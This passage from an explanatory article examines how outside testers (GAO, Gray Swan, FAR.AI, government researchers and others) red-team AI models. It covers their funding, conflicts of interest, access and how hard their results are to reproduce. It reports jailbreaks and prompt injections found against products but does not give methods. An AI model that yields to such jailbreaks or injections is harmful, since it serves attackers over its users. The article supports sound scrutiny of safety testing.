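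IBTimes UK reports that OpenAI then replayed the underlying requests with the newer GPT-6 Astra, which generally gave more refusals and safer alternatives. Of these cases, this is the closest to a repetition, although a vendor was repeating an outsider's test on a different model. Nobody outside the company verified the result. The replay turned an adaptive test into a static one, because the investigators had written their messages in response to an older model's answers and would presumably have written different ones to Astra. The replay is reasonable evidence that Astra handles those messages better, but weak evidence that the same investigators would have failed against it.

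### Who pays and who gets access

Most of these testers have some connection to the companies they test, or something to gain from the results.

| Tester | Kind of check | Funding and interests |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs | A vendor's test, carried out by a contractor | Anthropic commissioned it |
| FAR.AI | Different test | Non-profit research organisation |
| Gray Swan | Different test | Says it pays for its public tests; has worked with OpenAI and Nvidia |
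| GAO | Different test | Public body; a senator requested the investigation |
| Scale AI, on HarmBench | Same suite, other attacks | Sells data and evaluations to AI developers |
| Cisco | Different test | Sells AI security products |

A contractor that wants more work has a reason not to embarrass its client. The greater problem is that the client usually decides what to publish. Anthropic published some unflattering results alongside its result of zero, which counts in its favour, but readers can't know whether it left other commissioned tests unpublished.

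Independent researchers have the opposite incentive. A working attack on a famous product attracts attention, and someone who tries for a week and fails probably won't write about it. Readers therefore can't tell from published successes how many people tried, which makes the published success rates a poor guide to the typical attacker's chances. This hardly matters if the claim is only that an attack exists.

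Results that go against a tester's interests deserve some extra trust. Gray Swan developed 12 new benchmarks with Nvidia, according to iAfrica, and still ranked an Nvidia model last for prompt injection.

What testers find depends on their access as much as their funding. CyberScoop reports that government researchers in Britain and the United States have had access to Claude at several stages of development and to its jailbreak classifiers. They found prompt injections and a new universal jailbreak. Testers with this much access can find weaknesses far faster than a customer could, but the developer can withdraw that access. They may also be testing a prototype that differs from the finished product.

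Developers couldn't prepare for the GAO's covert tests, and the investigators used the same products as the public. But the investigators couldn't see how the safeguards worked, so when two companies deleted parts of the chat histories, the GAO couldn't tell whether this was a safeguard or an error.

Outside tests can be as hard to repeat as vendors' own. Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* says that the GAO withheld its prompts for safety reasons and that Anthropic asked for more detail to reproduce the results. Timm and colleagues also removed details of successful attacks from their public report, but they sent the developers an unredacted version before publication and offer it to governments and established security researchers. Other readers have to take FAR.AI's counts on trust, much as they would a vendor's.
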